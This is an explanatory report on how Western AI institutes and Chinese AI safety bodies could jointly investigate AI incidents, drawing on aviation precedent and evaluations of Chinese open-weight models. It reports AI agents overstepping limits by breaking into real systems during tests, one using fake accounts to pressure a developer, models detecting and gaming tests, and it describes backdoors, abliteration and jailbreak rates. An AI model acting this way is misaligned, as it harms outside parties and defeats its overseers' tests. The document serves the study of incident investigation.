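# Crisis technical cooperation between Western AI institutes and Chinese AI safety bodies

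## The institutes, the Chinese bodies and the question

Crisis technical cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) means that experts from different countries work out together why an AI system caused serious harm and how to prevent it from happening again. Between Western countries and China, this is so far mostly a prospect. Both sides have bodies that test advanced AI models, but these developed separately. The Western ones belong to an international network that does not include China, and a group of Chinese research bodies has formed its own association. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm through misuse, malfunction or unintended action. A channel can carry a warning, but someone must then find out what happened, and the people with the skills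 and evidence to do that live in countries that compete over AI.

### What an AI institute does

An AI institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Governments began founding them in 2023 to have their own expertise on a technology that private companies were building very fast. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a paper published by the Washington think tank CSIS in autumn 2024, lists three jobs for the institutes: basic research on safety, tests of new models, and guidance for companies and the public. It is unusual for one government office to do all three.

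The institutes test models before and after release. Before release, a company gives an institute's staff access to the model. The staff try to get it to do dangerous work, such as breaking into a computer network or giving real help with a biological weapon, and they check how easily a user could get around its safeguards. The company gets the results in time to make changes before release. Afterward, the institute can keep testing with the same access as any customer, or with more if the company allows it.

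Nearly all of this depends on voluntary agreement. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company was working on a deal to give the American institute early access to its next model, and the institute's then director, Elizabeth Kelly, spoke of commitments from all the leading developers. A company that refuses usually breaks no law, and an institute that finds something alarming usually cannot order anyone to hold the model back. CSIS compares the institutes to the US agency that crash-tests and rates cars. The testing is broadly similar, but that agency can also force a recall. The European Union is a partial exception because its AI Office, which represents it in the network, also has duties under the binding AI Act.

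The American and British governments launched the first two institutes in November 2023. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in June 2025, under the Trump administration. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British science and technology ministry and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Testing advanced models is still central to both institutes' work.

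The network grew out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its first ten members met in San Francisco that November: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its founding statement left the work rather open. Members might coordinate research, share information and develop tests together. "Western institutes" is a convenient but loose label, since the group includes Kenya and Japan. China is not a member, and the reasons are disputed.

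China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), appeared in February 2025, just before an AI summit in Paris. It is a coalition of existing research bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, rather than a new government office. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), the association described its role as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with research institutions abroad, and the summit's list of side events presented it as the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute. DigiChina also warns that translation can cause misunderstanding. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese and a British expert can agree to talk about AI safety while one of them is perhaps thinking of national security or hackers.

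### Models, weights and evaluations

An AI model of the kind the institutes test is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model handles its training material well. Nobody can tell from reading the weights what the model will do in a given situation, but anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

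The main difference between types of model is therefore who has a copy of the weights. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on machines it controls, and customers send their requests over the internet. The company can log those requests, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights, and anyone can download and run them. A current example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the model's page on the file-sharing site Hugging Face, provides all 2.8 trillion of its parameters (another word for weights) and the few lines of code that start it. A model of that size needs expensive hardware, but people can rent the hardware. The developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them on their own machines.

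An outside investigator can hold a complete copy of an open-weight Chinese model and still not know what its developers trained it on, or which faults they had already noticed. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which adds the training data and code so that others can study how the model was made or rebuild it. Few developers release all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

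An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, to work through a task in many steps with little supervision. A chatbot's bad advice takes effect only if a person acts on it, but an agent acts by itself. An investigator would often want to see the log of the agent's steps first, if someone has kept one.

Model evaluation uses structured tests to find out what a model can do and what it tends to do. Testers set tasks, fix the conditions and score the results. The conditions matter a great deal because the same model may fail with one attempt and no tools but succeed with fifty attempts and good tools. In a recent evaluation, the research group Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on security fixes for the American browser Firefox. The code for these fixes was already public, but the fixes had not yet reached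 users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises the October 2026 result, in which the model turned the fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A small criminal gang could afford to develop attacks at that price.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

The best Chinese models are now close behind the best American ones. When Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale in October 2026, before releasing the weights, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on an index that combines many tests. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, compares this with 53 for the latest models from OpenAI and Google and for one of Anthropic's, and 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the only one ahead. No model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had come so near the top before. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights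 leadership*, lists software security among the model's strengths, which is useful both to people who defend networks and to people who attack them.

A launch score dates quickly because each new American release reopens the gap. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, based on how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, it put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind. Earlier estimates in 2026 were somewhat higher than the figure for Kimi. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January on its own index, and Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

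These figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States, but the two comparisons nearly coincide at present because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. The figures also measure general ability among models already on the market, and the lag in one dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. With a lag of three or four months, a worrying ability that testers first see in a closed American model in spring may be in a free download by late summer, beyond the control of any company or government.

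### Why the evidence is split

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, points out that a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen can cause catastrophic harm anywhere. That harm can arrive within hours because an agent can work around the clock and across borders, while the evidence stays where it is.

Suppose somebody downloads a Chinese open-weight model, builds an agent on it and runs it on rented servers in Europe, and the agent shuts down the computers of an American hospital chain. The hospitals and the American investigators have the traces of the break-in. The European hosting company may have the agent's log. The developer in China has the training data, the results of its pre-release tests and the engineers who know how the model behaves. There are at least four possible explanations. The person may have ordered the attack, or the agent may have gone well beyond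 a harmless instruction. Somebody may have retrained the model after downloading it to strip out its safeguards. Or the fault may have been in the original weights, in which case every other copy has it too. Each explanation calls for a different response, and nobody with only part of the evidence can easily tell which is correct. If the model were a closed American one and the victim were in China, the American company would have the record of every request and the Chinese side would have the evidence of the damage.

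Any government in such a crisis would also consider whether the rival state had caused the incident on purpose. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing has warned that where mistrust between great powers is already deep, an AI-enabled cyber incident could easily be mistaken for intentional escalation. A shared technical finding would be most valuable in this situation but also hardest to get, because each side would suspect the other of shaping the evidence.

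The governments have some common ground. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* lists a joint declaration on the dangers of advanced AI, United Nations resolutions that both countries signed, and an agreement to limit the use of AI in the control of nuclear weapons. Their one round of official AI talks under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, is a less encouraging precedent. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, sent political and foreign policy officials, whose main interest, by the Carnegie Endowment's account, was in getting export controls lifted. More than two years then passed without another official meeting on AI. Xiao (2026), deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, found this remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite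 Mutual Distrust*, given the growing number of incidents with frontier systems.

Contact between the US and Chinese presidents has resumed, but the rivalry continues. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that when the two met in November 2026, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for the technology to stay under human control. A day later the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, praised what the two had agreed about military AI. He also said that America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers were already using, was to keep its lead. Any joint work on an incident would have to happen between these rival governments. The question is whether their experts could still examine the same evidence and reach a finding that both governments believe, and what could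 take the place of that if they cannot.

### Timeline

- November 2023: At a summit at Bletchley Park, the British and American governments launched the first two AI institutes, and China and the United States both signed a declaration on AI risks.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva.
- May 2024: Governments meeting in Seoul, China not among them, committed themselves to a network of AI institutes.
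- November 2024: Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- November 2024: The network met for the first time, in San Francisco.
- February 2025: CnAISDA made its debut alongside the AI summit in Paris.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi, meeting in Beijing, agreed to open a dialogue between their governments on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed.
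- 20 September 2026: American officials in New York proposed an alert system for AI incidents to their Chinese counterparts, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.
- 24 September 2026: Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up the incident channel, which the White House announced in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).
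- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, by Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

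## What counts as joint analysis of an AI incident

Two governments can cooperate over an AI incident at four levels: notification, exchange of technical information, parallel analysis and joint analysis. The levels differ in what each side hands over and in how much either side can be sure of afterwards.

### The four levels

Notification means that one government tells another that an incident has happened, with no duty to explain or investigate it. The government that receives the message can put its own network defenders on alert, but it does not learn the cause. As far as the public record shows, the US-China incident channel goes no further than notification. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said by mid-November who would staff the channel, which incidents call for a warning, or what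 either side should do after one. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

In an exchange of technical information, the sender adds facts the other side can use, such as the model's name and version, the internet addresses the attack came from, the software flaw the agent exploited, or an extract from the agent's log. The receiver can then find out whether its own systems are affected and how to protect them. But the sender chooses what to include, and the receiver has no good way to tell what is missing. Kyle Chan of Brookings, whom EconoTimes also cites, thinks US-China cooperation might start with this kind of exchange, limited to information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder it.

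In a parallel analysis, two teams examine the same evidence separately and then compare results. The teams must share the evidence or identical copies of it. The comparison shows both governments whether a finding depends on who made it. Rivals may like this arrangement because neither team has to let foreigners into its laboratory or explain all of its methods. But if the results differ, nobody is responsible for working out why.

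In joint analysis, experts from both sides work on shared evidence towards a common finding. It is the only level designed to give both governments the same explanation of why the incident happened. The term is easy to use loosely, but Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation offers a stricter standard. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed or built the aircraft may each send an accredited representative. According to guidance from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025), these representatives can examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see all relevant evidence as soon as possible and attend read-outs of the flight recorders. They can also take part in meetings on causes, comment on the draft final report and ask for their comments to appear with the final version.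 In return, they must hand over all the relevant information they have, and they may not reveal the progress of the investigation without the leading country's consent.

Applied to AI, this would mean that a Chinese expert helping an American investigation could read the agent's log at the same time as the Americans, ask for a test under different conditions, join the team's discussions about the cause, and have a dissent printed with the report. Without a say on the cause, the expert would only be exchanging information. Annex 13 has a lesser status for countries whose citizens died or suffered serious injuries in the crash. Their delegate may visit the site, receive facts that the leading country has approved for release, and get a copy of the final report, but has no right to take part in the investigation. A government under pressure to look cooperative could offer a rival this lesser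 status and call the investigation joint.

### Who holds the evidence

Investigators of an AI incident need six kinds of evidence. Who has each kind depends mainly on whether the model is open-weight, closed, or unreleased.

| Evidence | What investigators can learn from it | Open-weight model | Closed model | Model still inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whether the same model does the same thing again | Anyone who downloads them, but perhaps only the user if the user altered them | The developer | The developer |
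| Activity logs | What the agent did, step by step | The user or a hosting company, if either kept them | The developer for requests and replies, the customer for steps on its own machines | The developer, or an outside body that ran the test |
| Instructions given to the model | Whether a person asked for the harm | The user | The customer and the developer | The developer or the tester |
| Connected tools | What the agent was able to reach | The user | The customer, and the developer for any tools it supplied | The developer, or whoever built the test |
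| Training records | Why the model tends to behave as it does | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Traces on the victim's systems | What damage the agent did, and when | The victim | The victim | The victim |

Outsiders can freely test an open-weight model, but the log and the instructions are with an unknown user, who may well be the culprit and may have deleted them. With a closed model, one company has most of what investigators need, so the work is quicker if the company helps and very hard if it refuses or if secrecy rules forbid it to help. If the company has not yet released the model, the victim is worse off, because they may not know that an AI agent was involved until the company chooses to say so.

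After an AI incident, the closest thing to a flight recorder is the agent's log, which may be abroad, as in the earlier example of the American hospital chain. In a plane crash, the flight recorders are in the wreckage, so the country where the plane came down usually has the best evidence of the cause from the start.

### What a denial is worth

We can use invented numbers to illustrate why it matters which level the two sides reach. In the hospital shutdown example, suppose the victim's government thinks there is an 80% chance that a rival state ordered the shutdown and a 20% chance that it was an accident. The rival then sends a bare denial. It would send one, say, 95% of the time if it had caused an accident, and 80% of the time even if it had ordered an attack.

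Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. Analysts multiply each explanation's starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true. To get the updated probability of an attack, they divide the product for an attack by the sum of the products for all the explanations.

Now suppose the government gets stronger evidence than a denial. Experts it trusts run the same model under the same conditions, and the model does the same harm without being told to. Suppose they would reproduce such a fault after 70% of accidents but only 5% of attacks.

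| Evidence | Attack | Accident | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% |
| A bare denial | 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 | 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 | 0.64 ÷ 0.83, about 77% |
| A fault that trusted experts reproduced | 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14 | 0.04 ÷ 0.18, about 22% |

A denial hardly changes the estimated probability that the incident was an accident, because it is only about 1.2 times as likely after an accident as after an attack. A reproduced fault is 14 times as likely after an accident. A notification can include a denial, but reproducing the fault requires access to the model's weights, its instructions and the list of connected tools.

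The test is also risky for a government that knows it is innocent. In this example, the experts fail to reproduce the fault after 30% of accidents, perhaps because nobody kept the exact instructions. By the same arithmetic, a failure raises the estimated probability of an attack from 80% to about 93%, so the government might hesitate to invite the experts in.

The example allows for only two explanations. It leaves out a criminal using a foreign model without any state's help, which a real investigation would have to consider. It also takes the starting 80% as given, though officials in a crisis would be guessing at that figure. The most fragile assumption is the 5%, which holds only if the rival cannot easily plant a fault, or choose a model with a known fault as cover for an attack. If the victim's government thought the rival could do this in half of all attacks, a reproduced fault would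 lower its estimate only to about 74%, hardly lower than after the denial. A demonstration in the rival's own laboratory, on a copy the rival had picked, might be no more convincing. The victim's experts would have to check for themselves that the copy was the right one.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI companies found that their own models had broken into other people's computers during training or tests. These incidents are a fairly easy test of the four levels because they were not disputes between rival governments.

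OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July, when it announced that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the working systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how this news led the company to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, and it encouraged other laboratories to search their records too. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google later confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

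OpenAI was also reviewing its records, and by 12 August its security staff had documented a case from Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data.

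OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, using an inbox for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day. Staff saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed on 15 September, with some outside help, that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI institute heard about the case nine days after the email arrived. The agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, more than three months after the break-in, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Guardian.

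OpenAI's email was a notification with some technical information. It explained how the model had made the server run its commands, said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. This was enough for the agency to find the vulnerability and begin to fix it. The agency could not learn from its own server why an agent with a research task had decided to break in, because OpenAI had the log, the instructions and the model. OpenAI later said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a full account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and offered to help Australia develop practical ways for developers and governments to disclose such cases. White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to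 Australia Medicare portal breach*, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised in person to a parliamentary committee. Australia waited 84 days for a first message, even though it is a friendly country with an AI institute in the network.

Preparing records for an outside investigator can reveal incidents that an internal search missed. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did in tests, and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth in August while compiling transcripts for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. The incident dated from January and was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them, Claude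 reviewed those, and no further case of similar severity turned up. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests that the same outside partner had built. The test environment was connected to the open internet by mistake, while the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to the company's operational security and two faults in the models, which it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This account is plausible, but it came from the company that made the models, had all the transcripts and used one of its own models to read them. Anthropic evidently saw this problem, because it planned an independent review with METR.

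A separate case involving UK AISI came close to a proper parallel analysis. The institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately enabled internet access, as was its normal practice at the time, and the model was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 43 runs. In nine of them, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. In one instance, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. UK AISI published a first report on 4 August, and in October UK AISI and Anthropic released separate studies side by side.

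Here the institute had run the test and the company had made the model, so each began with evidence that the other needed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both considered Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being tested. If the second explanation is right, the improvement may vanish outside the laboratory. The two teams were on good terms and had nearly three months, but they could agree only on what the models did, not on why. American and Chinese teams might reach the same limited agreement. That would be useful, but a government that suspects an attack mostly wants to know why the model acted as it did.

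### China Eastern flight 5735

American and Chinese investigators have already worked together on a disaster that did not involve AI. On 21 March 2022, China Eastern Airlines flight 5735, a Boeing 737-800, fell from 29,000 feet into a mountainside in southern China, killing all 132 people aboard. China notified the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) the same day, which began American participation, according to Air Freight News. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) led the investigation, and Annex 13 gave the Americans a place in it because the aircraft was designed and built in the United States. Pandemic rules delayed the American investigators' trip, but the Los Angeles Times (2022) reported on 6 April that they had arrived the weekend before. There were seven of them, according to Flying.

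The Americans' main contribution was technical. The crash had badly damaged both flight recorders, and the CAAC had trouble reading them. Fear of Landing's *Fuel Switches in the Cutoff Position on China Eastern flight 5735* describes how engineers from the two countries then worked on the memory modules together, in the CAAC's laboratory in Beijing and the NTSB's in Washington. The first download from the cockpit voice recorder was an unintelligible mixture of stutters, echoes and noise. NTSB engineers worked out that the recorded sound was intact and that the damage was to the chip's address lines, the connections that let a reader fetch the data in the right order. They rebuilt the connector, straightened its bent pins one at a time, and recovered all four audio channels in excellent quality.

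Fliegerfaust's *China Eastern MU5735* reports that engineers could read five of the six memory chips in the flight data recorder, which logs the controls and engines, and recovered about 83% of the data. It adds that four NTSB engineers and six CAAC staff prepared the resulting 33-page report. The report is dated 1 July 2022, a little over three months after the crash. Its central finding is that the fuel switches of both engines moved from "run" to "cutoff" while the aircraft was cruising normally.

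The report describes the data and how the engineers recovered them, but gives no cause. Chen and Broderick note in *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* that the NTSB's analysis found no technical fault that would explain the crash. Former US investigator Jeff Guzzetti told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal, that the control movements looked like a struggle in the cockpit, though he did not think them conclusive. In *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022*, Regan quotes Tony Stanton, another expert, warning that the data do not prove "motive, intent, or who moved the switches". The voice recording might settle some of this, but the NTSB gave the audio to the CAAC and, following its normal practice, kept no copy.

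China has never published a final report. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international pilots' federation, says that the country leading the investigation should publish one within twelve months if it can, and must otherwise issue a progress statement on every anniversary. The CAAC issued statements in 2023 and 2024, but none in 2025 or 2026. In the 2024 statement it reported no problems with the crew's qualifications, the maintenance, the weather or the cargo, and did not mention the fuel switches. When a Chinese citizen asked for the progress report in May 2025, the CAAC refused on the grounds of "national security and social stability". It had earlier denied that the crash was intentional.

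The switches became public through an American law. Under the U.S. Code, the NTSB must keep its records of a foreign crash investigation closed until the other country issues its final report or two years have passed since the accident, whichever comes first, and then must release them. Annex 13 forbids participants to publish without the leading country's consent, but the United States had formally declared that it differed from the Annex on this point. *MU5735 Files Released Under FOIA* reproduces emails from March 2024 in which the American lead investigator, Sathya Silva, explained this to Lin Hang, head of accident investigation at the CAAC. She wrote that the two years were about to run out and that she would have preferred the data to come out in China's own final report. Lin thanked her team for its "great support" and agreed to discuss the matter by video. Nobody outside saw the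 data for another two years. In January 2026, a Chinese citizen requested the records under American freedom of information law, and on 29 April the NTSB released 1,959 of the 2,818 pages it had found.

The investigation of Flight 5735 met most of the tests for joint work in Annex 13. The two sides shared the physical evidence, read out the data together and recorded what they found. The analysis was incomplete as a joint effort because they never published a common finding about the cause. That may matter less in a crisis between governments than it does to the families of the dead. Officials in both capitals knew about the fuel switches from July 2022, and the Americans did not have to rely on China's account because their own engineers had helped recover the data. A government that fears it is under attack needs this kind of knowledge before it needs a published report.

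The case was easier than an AI incident would be, partly because nobody suspected the United States of bringing down the aircraft, or China of doing it to harm the United States. Neither team was therefore gathering evidence against the other's government. Before the crash, Annex 13 had also settled who would lead the investigation, who could attend and what they could see. If the leading country publishes nothing, the other participants can ask it for permission to publish the safety issues themselves, and should go ahead if it doesn't answer within 30 days. The US-China incident channel has no published rules of this sort. After an incident with a Chinese model, the two governments would have to negotiate access to each log and each laboratory while hospitals or power stations were still out of action.

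## What Western institutes can learn about a Chinese model on their own

Western institutes can study most of the leading Chinese models without permission, because the developers publish the weights. An institute in Washington, London or Tokyo could start work on the day of an incident. CAISI has published six evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025, one of them with UK AISI, and Japan's institute has run its own tests. This work gives a fair idea of how far an investigation could get before anyone in China agreed to help.

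### Running the model again

Investigators would first need a working copy of the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the American centre got one. Z.ai is the name Zhipu uses outside China, and GLM-5.2 preceded the GLM-5.3 that Epoch AI tested on Firefox. CAISI's staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. They chose a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve it to its customers. They then repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores and got the same results, so a setup mistake was unlikely. After an incident, investigators could also compute a checksum, a short fingerprint of a file, to see whether a copy from an attacker's server is identical to the published one.

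The next step is to rebuild the conditions of the incident, which is easy to get wrong. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its task, carries out its commands and returns the results. In October 2026, Japan's AI institute published a test of GLM-5.3 on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The test, ExploitBench, gives up to 16 points per flaw, depending on how much control the model's attack code gains over the program. According to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026), GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 points, far below the older GLM-5.2's 2.80. Staff found from the records that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never called the tool that runs and scores the code. They changed three harness settings, which mostly affected whether the model got its earlier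 reasoning back, and the average rose to 8.34.

In a real incident, the first run would have misled the government, because the institute would have reported that the model could hardly have written the attack code. In the previous section's invented example, a failed rerun raised the estimated probability of a deliberate attack from 80% to about 93%, and a badly configured harness could cause that failure. The low score looked odd to the Japanese staff because they had an older model to compare with. An engineer from Z.ai could perhaps have identified the wrong setting in an afternoon.

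Models also behave differently from run to run, so a single run proves little. If a fault appears in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Investigators need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one run out of ten, and 2,995 runs for a fault that occurs in one out of a thousand. The Japanese institute estimated the usage fees for GLM-5.3 at about $16.57 per task, so 2,995 runs would cost roughly $50,000, which any institute can pay. These run counts assume that the fault is as frequent in the laboratory as it was in the field.

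Once the fault appears, investigators can look for it in other versions. The Japanese staff reran GLM-5.2 with the corrected settings. It averaged 3.37 points and never reached the highest level of control, which GLM-5.3 reached in eight tasks. After an incident, the same comparison would show whether a fault was new and which other copies in circulation have it. If investigators recovered a copy that the attacker had retrained, they could also run it beside the original to see whether the retraining had caused the harm.

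With the weights, researchers can also record the numbers that pass through the model's layers as it runs, find a pattern that accompanies a behaviour, such as refusing a request, and suppress the pattern to see whether the behaviour stops. Attackers use a version of this method, known as abliteration, to remove refusals. For an investigator, suppressing a pattern can give better evidence of what causes a behaviour than the model's own explanation, though researchers can seldom trace a long chain of decisions this way. The model's written reasoning is easier to follow but may not fully explain why the model acts.

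A model may also detect that it is being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to Neo Research and names Kimi K2.6 as another of the models. If a model behaves well in the rerun, investigators therefore cannot be sure that it behaved well during the incident.

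Even a successful rerun with well-known software could make a model look more inventive than it is if the model relies on code it remembers from training. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in public software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. It repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when the testers forbade it.

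### What the weights leave out

Researchers can extract fragments of training text from a model, but they cannot reconstruct the full training set, or the decisions that shaped it, from the weights. In its online catalogue, the chipmaker NVIDIA lists the training data size, collection method and labelling for Kimi K3, a July 2026 model from Moonshot AI, as "Undisclosed". Without these records, an outsider can show that a fault exists but can only guess where it came from.

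The developer's own test results are usually missing too. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 releases by nine leading Chinese companies. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine of those had it by launch. The companies may well have tested more in private. After an incident, any private testing would be one of the first things to ask the developer about, because a company that had seen the fault before release could also know what triggers it.

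Some safeguards are not included in the downloadable weights. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 several layers of protection, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Z.ai can run these systems on its own service, but people who download the weights can leave them out. A Western team with the weights would therefore be testing something different from what Z.ai's paying customers use. It would also lack Z.ai's customer records and any unreleased versions of the model, which might show at which stage of training the fault appeared.

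Hidden sabotage is harder still to rule out. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model to appear only after a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase. Repeated runs do not help here, since even a million runs without the trigger would not reveal the backdoor. The American government evidently worries about this. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from CAISI's parent agency that uses a new name for the centre, lists backdoors in adversaries' systems among the things the centre must assess. Finding a trigger would give testers strong evidence of tampering, though not of who had done it, but if they found none, suspicious officials could still believe that one existed.

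Chinese testers have less access when the model is American, because the strongest American models are closed. They can send requests to a service if the company lets them, but they cannot rerun a fixed copy or look inside it. Comparisons by Chinese developers are not a substitute for that access. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI had built. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities began building their own safety benchmark in July 2026, though a benchmark would not give them the weights of a closed model.

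### CAISI's evaluations and the objections to them

CAISI's six evaluations used different tests and different comparison models, so their results do not form a single series.

| Date | Chinese model | Compared with | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek models, including R1-0528 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4 | The best US model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best |
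| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Other Chinese models | The most capable Chinese model at its release |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Leading US models | About eight months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and others | Level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, tested with UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and leading US models | Better than GLM-5.2 at cyber tasks, well below the US models |
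| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Other open-weight models | The most cyber-capable open-weight model |

The DeepSeek evaluation drew most attention for its security results. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that R1-0528 was 12 times more likely than the American models to be hijacked, which happens when malicious text makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. When testers used jailbreaks, prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also echoed Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

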